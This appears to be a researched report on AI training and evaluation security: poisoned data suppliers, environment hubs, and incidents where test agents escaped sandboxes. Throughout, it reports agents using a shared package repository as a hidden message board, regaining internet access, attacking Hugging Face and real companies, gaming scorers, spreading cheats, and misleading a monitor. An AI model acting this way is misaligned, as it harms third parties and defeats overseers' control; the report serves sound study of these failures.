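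AI developers worried more about their own secrets. A supplier like Mercor sees what tasks its customers want and how they want answers judged, so one breach could expose the secrets of several competitors. The Next Web, citing Wired, reported that the thieves may have obtained details of how customers select data and train models. Mercor says the impact on customer information was very limited, because many customers work on their own platforms.

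Meta paused its work with Mercor while it investigated. A spokesperson confirmed the pause to the Wall Street Journal, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach*. Anthropic declined to comment, according to an extract from the Journal's article on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's site. OpenAI investigated but continued its projects. Meta's pause isn't evidence that it found anything wrong with its data.

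No one has publicly reported altered training data. Mercor's findings are about theft, specifically whose information the breach affected. To check for tampering, Mercor or its customers would have to compare the current datasets with trusted copies from before the break-in.

### Counting the other victims

In August, CloudSEK published a searchable list of more than 2,500 organisations that the wider campaign may have exposed. Its report also cites 434,000 "CI/CD pipelines" (the automated systems that test and release software), but CloudSEK told The Hacker News that this figure counts captured files and thefts of data, not distinct pipelines. One pipeline can run hundreds of times and produce a file each time.

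The list isn't a count of LiteLLM's victims either. CloudSEK got the files from confidential sources, and they cover malicious versions of Trivy and another scanner, KICS, as well as LiteLLM. A "high confidence" label means that CloudSEK is fairly sure whose system a file came from. It doesn't mean that anyone stole a working password or used it:

| Organisation | Secrets exposed | Runs recorded | CloudSEK's confidence |
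|---|---|---|---|
| X Corp | 3,459 | 1,153 | High |
| Cisco | 327 | 1,900 | High |
| Siemens | 21 | 138 | High |
| Volkswagen | 0 | 2,242 | High |

Volkswagen has the most runs of the four but no exposed secrets. CloudSEK also sells a service that monitors companies for this kind of exposure, and it wouldn't say whether any organisation on the list had disputed being included.

Outside CloudSEK's dataset, a few victims are well established. Checkmarx, which makes KICS, said that intruders used credentials stolen through the Trivy attack to get into its code repositories, which led to the publication of malicious files. CERT-EU, the security team for EU institutions, assessed with high confidence that the campaign had compromised a European Commission cloud account, from which attackers took about 92 gigabytes of compressed data.

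### How a theft could become tampering

Many credentials that let a program read data also let it change that data. A cloud key may let its holder edit a folder of tasks, and a code-hosting token may let its holder change a scoring script. A package registry token is meant for publishing new versions of a package.

The attackers had already used stolen credentials to tamper with software when they took LiteLLM's publishing password and changed what its users installed. PyPI describes a cycle in which malware steals tokens from developers' machines and the attackers use them to put malware in more packages. They soon did this to telnyx, another Python package. Proulx (2026) documents cruder changes at LiteLLM itself, where someone using a stolen GitHub account defaced 15 of the project's code repositories and wiped 182 personal ones.

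The step from there to training data is an inference. If an intruder at a data supplier found a key that allowed changes to finished datasets, they could do what the fake data provider did in Boisvert's direct-poisoning experiments, where 100 poisoned traces were enough. The customer would have less reason to be suspicious because the data would come from a supplier it already trusted. The intruder would also learn the required data format from stolen source code and sample tasks.

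This could fail if the key allows only reading, the storage system keeps old versions, or the customer already holds its own copy. The attackers might also have no interest in trying. CloudSEK describes TeamPCP as financially motivated, and demanding money for stolen files is far easier than making money from a model's hidden behaviour months later. A competitor or a government might see more value in the hidden behaviour, and it could buy stolen credentials without breaking in itself.

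Attackers can also keep using stolen keys after PyPI removes a malicious package, because removing it doesn't cancel the keys. In July, more than three months after PyPI removed the two versions, the FBI warned that criminals linked to the group would probably keep using stolen credentials long after the original break-ins, and told organisations to replace them.

### Shared environments as packages

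Developers increasingly share training environments the way LiteLLM's developers share code. On Prime Intellect's Environments Hub, an environment is a Python package. Its author puts the tasks, harness and scoring rules in a folder with a settings file that gives the name, version and dependencies. A command-line tool builds the package, records its hash and uploads it under the author's account. Other developers install it by giving the names of the owner and the environment, and they can request a particular version or take the latest.

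The training program then loads the environment as ordinary Python code. Unless the environment's author has arranged otherwise, that code runs alongside the training program and outside the agent's sandbox, where it may be able to read the developer's keys. An attacker who stole an author's upload token could therefore steal developers' keys, as TeamPCP did to LiteLLM's users, or change which answers earn a reward. Both risks follow from how the hub works, but neither attack is known to have happened there.

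Installing an environment usually draws on two package indexes, the hub for the environment and PyPI for its dependencies. In 2022, an attacker exploited a similar arrangement at PyTorch, the most widely used software for training neural networks. PyTorch kept one dependency of its nightly (daily development) version on its own index, and the attacker uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI. Pip chose the PyPI copy, so people who installed the nightly version on Linux from 25 to 30 December could get code that collected files and login keys. The attacker didn't need to steal a password or change PyTorch's code. PyTorch's developers responded by renaming the dependency and reserving the new name on PyPI. Prime Intellect's tools use uv, a newer installer that reduces this risk by taking a package from the first index that lists it, so a copy on a later index can't replace it.

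OpenEnv, a project from Meta and Hugging Face, packages an environment as a small server inside a container. The environment's author uploads the files to a Space, a Hugging Face repository that also runs an application. Another developer can download the container and run it, or connect to the copy already running on Hugging Face. A small client package connects the training program to the server. Each change to the files creates a new entry in the Space's history, which serves as the version record.

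This is safer in one respect, because the scoring code runs in the container, away from the training program's keys. But the client package is still outside code on the developer's machine. Connecting to a hosted copy also gives its owner more control than a package does, because the owner, or someone who has taken over the account, can change the tasks or rewards between runs without anyone installing a new version. Carlini and colleagues found much the same weakness in image lists.

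Hugging Face says it scans uploaded files for malware, unsafe model files and exposed passwords. Such scans could catch a known credential stealer, but they can't detect that a maths environment rewards the wrong answer. The hash that Prime Intellect's tool records wouldn't help either, because a thief with the author's token would upload a new file with its own valid hash. The main check on the scoring rules is another developer reading the code.

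Environment hubs also have far fewer people watching than PyPI does. People install LiteLLM 15 to 20 million times a week, yet nobody reported the malicious versions for 79 minutes. PyPI eventually received 13 reports. A malicious change to an environment with a few dozen users might go unreported for weeks, especially if it affected only the scoring, because a wrong reward doesn't freeze anyone's laptop. The first sign could be a model that has learned the wrong thing.

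## The package repository shared by OpenAI's test runs

Some developers keep agents away from public registries such as PyPI by giving them a package repository, an internal store that fetches packages for them and keeps copies. OpenAI used JFrog's Artifactory, which it ran on its own servers. Agents in separate sandboxes all used the same Artifactory, which doesn't isolate its users' activity from one another. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart used it to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

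Most of the public information comes from two accounts, both published on 26 August. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises a longer technical report. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* describes what Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in six days at OpenAI's offices. Two of them work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI didn't pay for their work, but it could remove non-public information from the text.

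### Notes left during training

The first messages date from training, two months before the attack. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it couldn't reach because its run had no internet access. OpenAI had made the task impossible by mistake. While trying to get round the restriction, the agent happened to write a file to Artifactory. Four days later, another agent needed a missing protein database and left a note there: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found the notes and added their own. They could do this without exploiting a flaw because OpenAI had given them all the same Artifactory password.

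By 26 May, agents had found a way to reach the internet through Artifactory, partly by using information from the notes. Around that time, an OpenAI team noticed one agent's messages and some of the forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to a test in which agents were using Artifactory as a message board, and the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. At least two groups of employees had therefore seen the board before July, but OpenAI says the leaders who handled the next alert still didn't know about it.

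The next alert came after heavy use by agents took Artifactory offline on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and stopped giving new runs the shared password. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents had a new message board a day later. Agents could no longer gain administrator rights the way they had before the repairs, but they could still see traces of one another's activity. According to Wijk and colleagues, they could leave messages with only the permissions needed to install a package.

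Erasing the messages didn't undo what the model had learned. Most of the agents in the July attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained while the first board was in use and didn't plan to release. The programmer Willison, summarising an OpenAI talk at the Black Hat security conference, says training of a "highly persistent" model, apparently the same one, began on 11 June. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to this model and found that serious kinds of unauthorised communication, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply during training. OpenAI thinks the habit carried over from tasks where agents were allowed to collaborate, and that training then reinforced it. The result resembles environment poisoning, although no outsider planted the habit, because the model learned from something its developer hadn't meant the environment to contain.

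### The attack in July

The July agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 security tasks. In each, an agent must use a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a secret string, called a flag. The benchmark includes 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had solved, some of which are probably impossible. These 198 made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

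| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July | Agents begin exchanging messages through the rebuilt Artifactory and regain internet access |
| 10 July | An agent finds 14 Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posts them on the board |
| 11 July | Agents run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds more join |
| 12 July | Many runs stop at the same moment, including those of the main coordinators |
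| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the remaining agents |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by an unknown attacker |
| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI prompts an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

Wijk and colleagues counted more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board between 8 and 13 July. About 37,000 of the messages shared information or ideas, and about 19,000 asked a question or made a request. The 1,200 agents that took part were a small share of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had started. Of the 533 active on the board during the main part of the attack, over 90% joined in. Most of the agents on the board had gone looking for a way to cheat, so the same share of agents in general wouldn't necessarily attack a company if invited. A few agents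 read the messages and refused to take part.

The researchers had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. They caught the model making errors, and about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. The overall counts are probably sound, because the researchers traced a random sample of 100 messages and concluded that the agents in their transcripts produced well over 95% of the board's activity. Many transcripts had gaps, so the transcripts captured only a little over 90% of the board's activity. The researchers' explanation of why the agents acted as they did is less certain.

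OpenAI writes that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, but Wijk and colleagues think they were mostly trying to learn how the scorer worked. The second explanation fits better with OpenAI's statement that most of the agents already had the right answer.

### What shared messages do to a score

A test score is supposed to measure what a model can do from a fresh start. On 9 July, an agent that had spent many hours on a task gave a file of notes to another agent with the same task and a much larger budget. The second run therefore began with the first one's work, and its score would count two attempts as one.

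This also makes comparisons unreliable. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it gave agents a range of reasoning budgets, some very large. Comparing results across those budgets would be misleading, because an agent with a small budget could read what one with a large budget had found. Agents running on the research model and on GPT-5.6 Sol used the same board, so a difference between the two models' scores might partly reflect what their agents had read there. These are inferences from the set-up, as neither report measures the distortion.

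The most direct threat to the scores was that agents worked out the correct flags without doing the tasks, and shared the method. OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag, so any agent could have passed by submitting it. The agents wrongly thought the scorer would also examine how they had obtained the flag, and much of their later activity was an attempt to get past this imaginary check. OpenAI says all this brought "no improvement on evaluation score". That may be true of the attack on Hugging Face, which couldn't improve on a flag that already passed, but it doesn't make the scores valid, because a run that submitted a shared flag would have passed without showing any skill at the task.

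Sharing the repository could also lower scores. Some agents near the end of their budgets volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help the other agents. Others agreed to such experiments only under pressure. Such a failure would be weak evidence about whether the agent could have solved its task.

Even if these effects cancelled out on average, the result would be less precise than it looked. Suppose a developer makes $n$ runs, each with the same chance of success, and the correlation between any two outcomes is $\rho$. The average is then only as precise as one from

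$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n - 1)\rho}$$

independent runs. With 100 runs and a correlation of 0.1, that is about nine. More runs hardly help, since $n_{\text{eff}}$ can never exceed $1/\rho$, which is ten in this case. The 0.1 is only an illustration. To estimate the real correlation, OpenAI would need to know which runs had read which messages.

### How far cheating can spread between agents

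Nobody ran a version of the July test without the message board, so the board's effect on behaviour is unknown. Controlled experiments give some idea of how large such an effect can be. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents got programming problems with one incorrect test, which every correct solution failed. Their instructions forbade them to write code aimed at passing that test and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task properly. Some could read a record of what their teammates had submitted.

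The best-known result is that 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. That contrast probably overstates the effect, because it comes from teams working freely. Agents who saw only honest work were presumably often on problems where cheating was harder. A later experiment in which Vaid planted the cheats gives a cleaner comparison:

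| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Luna's high starting rate probably comes from a sentence telling agents that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. When Vaid showed that sentence to Luna agents working alone, 44% cheated, the same as the starting rate. One accepted cheat still more than doubled that rate. If a developer had used these problems as a benchmark and counted passes, Luna's score would have risen from 44% to 96% with no change in the model's ability.

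Catching cheats didn't stop cheating from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then read the record cheated. This matters for a shared repository, where a failed run's text can stay readable after the scorer gives it zero. Honest work could also prompt cheating. When agents saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test, 14% cheated, while none did when the record was empty.

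Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated, and the record didn't mark any work as accepted. Cheating among the others rose from 11% in the next round to 30% three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings, cheating reached only 12%. None of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated on a second problem, so the cheating hadn't carried over from the first. But in a different experiment, agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a new problem later in the same conversation (70% against 32%).

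Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it could see an accepted cheat. The effect is therefore not inevitable, although this result for one model on one kind of task may not hold elsewhere. Vaid cites work by Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

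The experiments are only roughly comparable to what happened at OpenAI. About 80% of the agents ran on Luna, all the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most cases. The agents had permission to read the shared record, while OpenAI's agents had to find theirs. Vaid's figures estimate what can happen once text passes between runs, but not how often it will happen.

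### What the agents changed

Agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained administrator-level access to parts of its systems, so they might have been able to alter datasets or models that other developers use. OpenAI reports that the agents uploaded their own malicious datasets and used public dataset repositories to store stolen data and pass instructions. They also edited one of Hugging Face's private code repositories and proposed a change to it, but that change never reached the live service. OpenAI describes no changes to hosted models or to the existing contents of benchmarks, but such changes can't be ruled out because the agents held other people's credentials with permission to write. A dataset's owner could check for changes by comparing it with a copy from before July.

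Hugging Face told OpenAI that it had already replaced two of the credentials the agents had taken, and that it had found OpenAI's Artifactory address in its own investigation.

The clearest tampering with benchmark infrastructure took place inside OpenAI. Agents replaced Artifactory's container image for CyberGym, a related security benchmark, with one they controlled. The replacement kept the trusted name, so a later run that pulled the image from the shared store could have received theirs. OpenAI confirmed the swap but found no sign that any run had used the substitute. Wijk and colleagues also saw agents try to get Artifactory to serve modified images but never saw them succeed.

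Agents also took over a copy of CyberGym that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running, and used it as a base for the attack on Hugging Face. Modal says its own platform wasn't compromised. The agents downloaded private CyberGym files and put some of them in a public dataset as an encrypted archive. If the benchmark's answers become public, later scores on it may mean less, even though copying the files doesn't change the benchmark.

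### What OpenAI changed afterwards

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym and cut off its research sandboxes' access to Artifactory. It later removed Artifactory from the sandboxes altogether. It also began running each sandbox in a small virtual machine, which isolates the sandbox from the host computer more strongly than a container does. By 25 July, OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model and its derivatives.

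In the longer term, OpenAI plans to put two independent layers of network control around high-risk runs and to give those that need the web only a cached copy. It now requires automated monitoring of a model's written reasoning in every training run or test where the model uses tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also training models to report a broken task or stop, instead of looking for a way around it.

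According to OpenAI, the monitoring it now uses would have alerted staff more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but it isn't a fair test because OpenAI improved its monitors using lessons from this incident. Agents in a future incident might also write less openly about what they are doing.

Virtual machines and firewalls don't separate runs that share a service. OpenAI says it is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes can reach, which addresses this problem. Giving each run its own repository would close the channel the agents used in July, but Wijk and colleagues found that some agents also passed files through outside websites and Hugging Face datasets.

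### The packages uploaded to RubyGems

In September, researchers linked OpenAI's agents to an attack on the public registry RubyGems that had begun on Monday 11 May, when someone uploaded hundreds of malicious packages. More followed on Tuesday, and the registry stopped accepting new accounts, according to Risky Bulletin's *RubyGems disables sign-ups after attack on staff*. OffSeq's *Hundreds of Malicious Packages Force RubyGems to Suspend Registrations* reported that there were more than 500 malicious packages, all since removed, and that no existing package had been compromised. The Hacker News gave a figure of more than 2,000 in September, but that covers all of May, which may explain the difference.

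In *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026) say they believe OpenAI's agents uploaded the packages while trying to look things up on the web. Some packages used RubyDoc.info, a site that automatically builds documentation for Ruby packages, to run code. Others tried to steal RubyGems users' keys through a previously unknown flaw. Kitts and colleagues don't know whether these attempts succeeded.

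In *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, Willison (2026) gives three reasons for blaming OpenAI for the attack. Many packages had "oai" in the name, the author field or the email address. The code looked as if a language model had written it. The packages also fetched the same sort of documents, by similar methods, as agents that had misused some abandoned wikis, and OpenAI has confirmed that those agents were its own. Willison finds this third reason the most convincing. It is much stronger than the other two, because anyone can put "oai" in a name and many attackers use language models to write code. However, another developer's agents might also behave this way if given similar tasks.

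Kitts and colleagues relied on the public packages and conversations with the people who run RubyGems and RubyDoc.info. They had no access to the agents' reasoning or to OpenAI's logs, which could settle the question. The attribution is likely but unproven, and Muncaster (2026) overstates the evidence in *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* by writing that researchers "confirm" it. Kovacs (2026) writes in *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack* that OpenAI was investigating the report by 15 September.

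OpenAI can use the dates to check whether its agents uploaded the RubyGems packages. Its technical report on the Hugging Face incident lists a file written on 26 May as the earliest one its agents are confirmed to have put on an outside platform. If the packages came from its agents, they were uploading files at least 15 days before that, and OpenAI's review missed hundreds of uploads.

If Kitts and colleagues are right, one laboratory's runs put hostile code into a registry from which other developers' environments download packages. The immediate danger to those environments was probably small, because the packages were new and a developer would have had to install one by name. The attempt to steal keys was more serious, because TeamPCP used a stolen publishing credential to put malware into LiteLLM.

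## Safety tests connected to the live internet: the UK AI Security Institute and Irregular

OpenAI's agents had to find their own way onto the internet before they could attack Hugging Face. In two other sets of security tests, made public within weeks, the models already had internet access. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new models, had provided it on purpose. At Irregular, a security company that several large laboratories hire to test their models, the models had access even though they were told in their instructions that they were offline.

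The UK AI Security Institute and Irregular both used capture-the-flag tasks, in which an agent attacks a simulated network to find a hidden string. They ran the models without the filters that normally block help with hacking, to measure the models' full ability. Some agents then targeted real people and companies. These were accidents, and nobody has reported that an outsider rigged a score, but in both cases someone who wasn't running the test ended up controlling part of it.

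### Internet access as part of the design

The AI Security Institute (2026), in *Incident Report: unsanctioned agent behaviour during cyber testing*, explains that it was comparing a new cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks) with an older one. It allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, as a human attacker would. Across 122 runs, it later found 19 actions outside the scope of the test:

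| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of these came from one Mythos 5 agent. According to the technical report, which Willison excerpts, the agent searched GitHub for keywords from its task, found a stranger's project and apparently mistook it for part of the exercise. It proposed a change containing malicious code and created a second account to vouch for the first. A human maintainer rejected the change, and the institute found no resulting harm.

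The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, the institute's general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, an anonymity network, and staff stopped every run within an hour. The alert came up to three days after the activity began, and it depended on the agent having chosen to use Tor. The institute had no monitoring designed to watch the runs as they happened.

Faulty instructions probably contributed. In some runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task without going out of scope, although other agents misbehaved with correct instructions. The prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems they couldn't, but didn't explain what they could do on the open internet. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, Schneier (2026) concludes from the published prompt that the models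 found loopholes in the rules without breaking any. The wording supports that reading, but few testers would think to forbid an agent from inventing a fake code reviewer, and the institute says it hadn't been clear that models with safety training needed such instructions.

The institute's other tests already had fine-grained network controls, and it is now adding them to its cyber ranges. It is also building live monitoring, and it is checking that agents can solve each task by the intended route.

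### A token left in public

One Mythos 5 agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts and files. Later agents found the messages and followed the instructions. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* adds that an agent had exposed a GitHub access token in a public note, and that agents in other runs used the token to take over the same account and turn a shared repository into a message board.

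GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models that used a leftover token. It did so to check whether a system inside the range was contacting GitHub. OpenAI (2026), in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models*, says only that "another lab's agent" had left the token. That agent was almost certainly Anthropic's Mythos 5, because the institute attributes every other unsanctioned action to that model.

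As with the notes that OpenAI's agents shared, the second run didn't start fresh, but here the help came from another company's model. Sol's options therefore depended on which models the institute had tested before it, and when. If the institute had tested Sol first or alone, the token wouldn't have been there.

The same problem affects the counts of bad behaviour, which were 17 actions for Mythos 5 and 2 for Sol. They aren't a clean comparison of the two models' tendencies because the runs weren't independent. One of Sol's two actions began with a token that Mythos 5 had left behind. That action also included registering accounts with outside services, so Sol's count might have been two even without the token. But a model tested after Mythos 5 had more opportunities to misbehave than one tested before it.

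The leftovers probably didn't raise any scores. OpenAI says Sol's efforts failed, and a reader who summarized the technical report under Schneier's post says Mythos 5 never captured the flag in a run with unsanctioned actions. The leftovers may have lowered some scores, since an agent that spends hours on GitHub has less of its budget left for the range.

Destroying a sandbox at the end of a run doesn't remove what the agent posted elsewhere. OpenAI could erase the messages in its package repository by rebuilding a server it owned, but the institute had to work with GitHub to take down the material posted there. Until then, anyone could have found it.

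### A fictional company with a real domain

Irregular's best-known incident occurred in a test that has the model help a malicious employee break into a company's database. *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that Irregular's engineers invented a name for the employer. They normally check such names against existing companies and websites, but they missed a little-known domain with the same name. The model's instructions gave the simulated target's internal addresses, and most runs stayed within those addresses. In a few runs, models that had trouble with the simulated target found the real site and attacked it.

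Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, was the first disclosure. After OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, Anthropic searched 141,006 past runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. It found three incidents, covering six runs, but missed a fourth because the search had left out a set of transcripts. Anthropic later widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including those from training runs. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to read, and Anthropic found nothing else as serious.

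| Model | Runs | How it came to attack a real system | How the attack ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | It broke its own target by accident and couldn't abort the task | It used up its token budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | A real company had almost the same name as the fictional one | The site stopped responding, in the run Anthropic studied most closely |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | It published a malicious package on the real PyPI | The session timed out |
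| Internal research model | 1 | Its target shut down after 24 hours, so it searched nearby addresses | It recognised a real company and stopped |

Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July that an OpenAI model had also broken into a real website whose domain matched a fictional target's name. Meta disclosed on 5 August that Irregular's error had given a model internet access and that the model had exploited a weakness in another company's service, CTV News reported. The model was Muse Spark 1.1. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* quotes an unnamed source who said it also changed the other company's internal systems. When ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* compared the cases that month, Meta hadn't confirmed that claim or released a full report, so its review can't be compared with Anthropic's.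 Google later confirmed that Gemini had broken into three companies in May during a test that Irregular ran, according to a report that Willison links to.

Irregular's and Anthropic's accounts differ on how many things went wrong. Irregular traces the issue to a single evaluation scenario, but Anthropic describes a different fictional scenario for each of its first three incidents and a separate challenge for the fourth. "A single scenario" can therefore describe the name collision but not all four incidents. Anthropic also calls the open connection a "misunderstanding" in one place and a "misconfiguration" in another. Irregular considers some internet access necessary for realism and now plans to document each test's set-up with its customers, which suggests that the two companies had never properly agreed on what should be connected.

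Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. Anthropic's first count was 6 in 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. Both rates are low partly because the totals include many unrelated tests. Neither company gives the number of runs of the scenario with the name collision, which is needed to work out how much the collision distorted that test.

### What the stranger's site did to the result

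Once a model moved to the real domain, the difficulty of its task depended on how well a third party had secured its website. Irregular says the site lacked several common protections and was easy for most frontier models to exploit. Breaking into it would therefore have been much weaker evidence of a model's hacking ability than breaking into the target Irregular had designed.

The real site also supplied wrong answers. In the Opus 4.7 runs, the flag was the name of a user of the fictional company's chat application. The stranger's site had 433 users, and Claude searched them for the flag, though none of them could have been it. If Claude had submitted one, the scorer would have recorded a failure, even though the model had done much of what the test was meant to measure. A judge scoring the steps of the attack instead of the final answer might have counted the same run as a success. Neither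 company reports the scores.

The site also changed between runs. In the run that Anthropic examined most closely, Claude downloaded the email addresses of the site's users and deleted an account. It also found accounts with names like "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI agents had left. If so, what one run left behind became part of the next run's environment, as in the institute's tests. Those accounts could also have misled Claude, since a user named after a capture-the-flag contest makes a real website look like part of one.

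The Mythos 5 incident involved a second name that the testers didn't control. A document in the scenario told employees to install a Python package that didn't exist on PyPI, and Claude published one under that name. PyPI removed it within about an hour, but 15 real systems had installed it by then. Anthropic now believes that all 15 belonged to security companies checking new packages for malware. Claude took them for scripted characters in the exercise and got into one company's database with a password that the company had leaked.

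### Why the false statement matters

All of Anthropic's prompts in these incidents told Claude that it had no internet access. A model that believes this and then reaches a website has a sensible explanation available, which is that the website is fake. Cyber ranges are built to look realistic, so one convincing page proves little. For some evidence $e$, the odds that the internet is real are

$$\frac{P(\text{real} \mid e)}{P(\text{fake} \mid e)} = \frac{P(e \mid \text{real})}{P(e \mid \text{fake})} \times \frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{fake})}$$

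Suppose a model starts out 99% sure that the prompt is true. The evidence must be 99 times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation just to make the odds even. Seven clues, each twice as likely on the real internet, would be enough if they were independent, but they aren't, because a designer who faked one website well would probably fake the others well too.

So a model could attack a real company because it honestly believed the target was part of the test, or it could have good reason to suspect the target was real and carry on. Its actions would look the same in both cases. The first case is mainly a fault in the test, while the second is a fault in the model, and the test was partly meant to detect dangerous models.

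In July, Anthropic favoured the first explanation, calling the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It has since withdrawn that assessment. In a later review, Anthropic concluded that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote, and described the models' reasoning as biased and their behaviour as reckless.

Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool output from the incident in isolation, and the copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Claude had clearly said so about 1% of the time. Anthropic attributes the gap to bias from the context. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the copies hadn't seen the prompt, which falsely said the machine was offline. A reasonable reader would have taken that statement into account, so part of the gap may come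 from the prompt.

Anthropic's replay experiments are more convincing because the prompt stayed the same. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from a point just before it committed to uploading the package and added clues that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it kept acting outside its sandbox about 45% of the time either way. The model's belief affected its actions only when a line of output stated outright that the host was on the public internet. It then always dropped the original plan, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated place to upload the package.

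Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised the website as real and assumed that the company had agreed to take part, because the site was reachable from the exercise network. The false statement made that assumption more natural, because anything a supposedly offline machine can reach looks as if someone connected it deliberately. Adding a notice that access wasn't permitted cut the rate at which Claude acted against the site from 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining activity was reading. Adding a domain record that showed an established business made almost no difference.

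In July, the internal research model stopped after it identified its target as real, but this was partly luck. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. When Anthropic instead gave the model a clear way to abandon a broken task, the model always used it within four turns of finding that its target was gone.

The false premise can mislead a monitor too. Anthropic ran one of its offline monitors, itself a language model, on the Mythos 5 transcript. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions, having accepted Claude's written reasoning that everything was simulated. Without that reasoning, it flagged about half.

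Telling an agent truthfully that it is connected to the internet wouldn't remove all doubt about what it believes. The institute had given its agents the internet to use, and traces quoted in iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* show that the agent decided GitHub was probably "genuinely real". It still appears to have treated the developers there as characters in the exercise. The institute can't say when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, but it can rule out that the agent was only believing what its testers had told it.

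### What a deliberate outsider could have reached

The owner of the matching domain controlled everything a model saw there, including the pages, the user list and whether the site responded. The owner could also have recorded how each model attacked, which in a pre-release test is information about an unreleased product. There is no sign that anyone did this. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached by the end of July hadn't noticed the intrusions.

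In the institute's test, anyone who found the exposed token had the same access to the GitHub account as the agents, so they could have read or changed the notes that later runs relied on. People without the token could still reply to the agents in public. Several did so in good faith, including one who warned that the proposed change contained malware. The agent then spent part of its run arguing with them, and an agent repeating the same task wouldn't have met the same people.

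An outsider could have wasted an agent's time or fed it false information much more easily than given it a passing score. The institute's flags existed only inside its range, and neither account suggests that a stranger could reach a scorer. An outsider would also have had to know that a test was under way, and only a tiny share of Irregular's runs ever left the simulation. These limits don't protect anyone who trains on the traces, which now contain text that strangers wrote.

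Irregular has disabled the affected test and now proposes to recheck fictional names before every run, since someone can register a matching domain long after the engineers have chosen a name. Reserved domain endings such as .test and .example avoid the problem because nobody can register a domain that uses them, but the model would recognize immediately that its target was invented.

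## Test answers on the open web and votes from the public

In one of Irregular's tests, Claude searched a stranger's website for an answer that wasn't there. Agents taking ordinary knowledge tests sometimes do find the answer online, because somebody has posted the test. Researchers call this search-time contamination, and it gives outsiders some influence over a result without breaking into anything. Outsiders decide the result directly on leaderboards that rank models by public vote.

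### Looking up an answer or remembering it

A model can also know a test's answers because it saw them in training. According to The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know*, MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5% of BrowseComp, a benchmark meant to test web research, with no internet access. It probably solved some of those problems from general knowledge rather than memorised answers.

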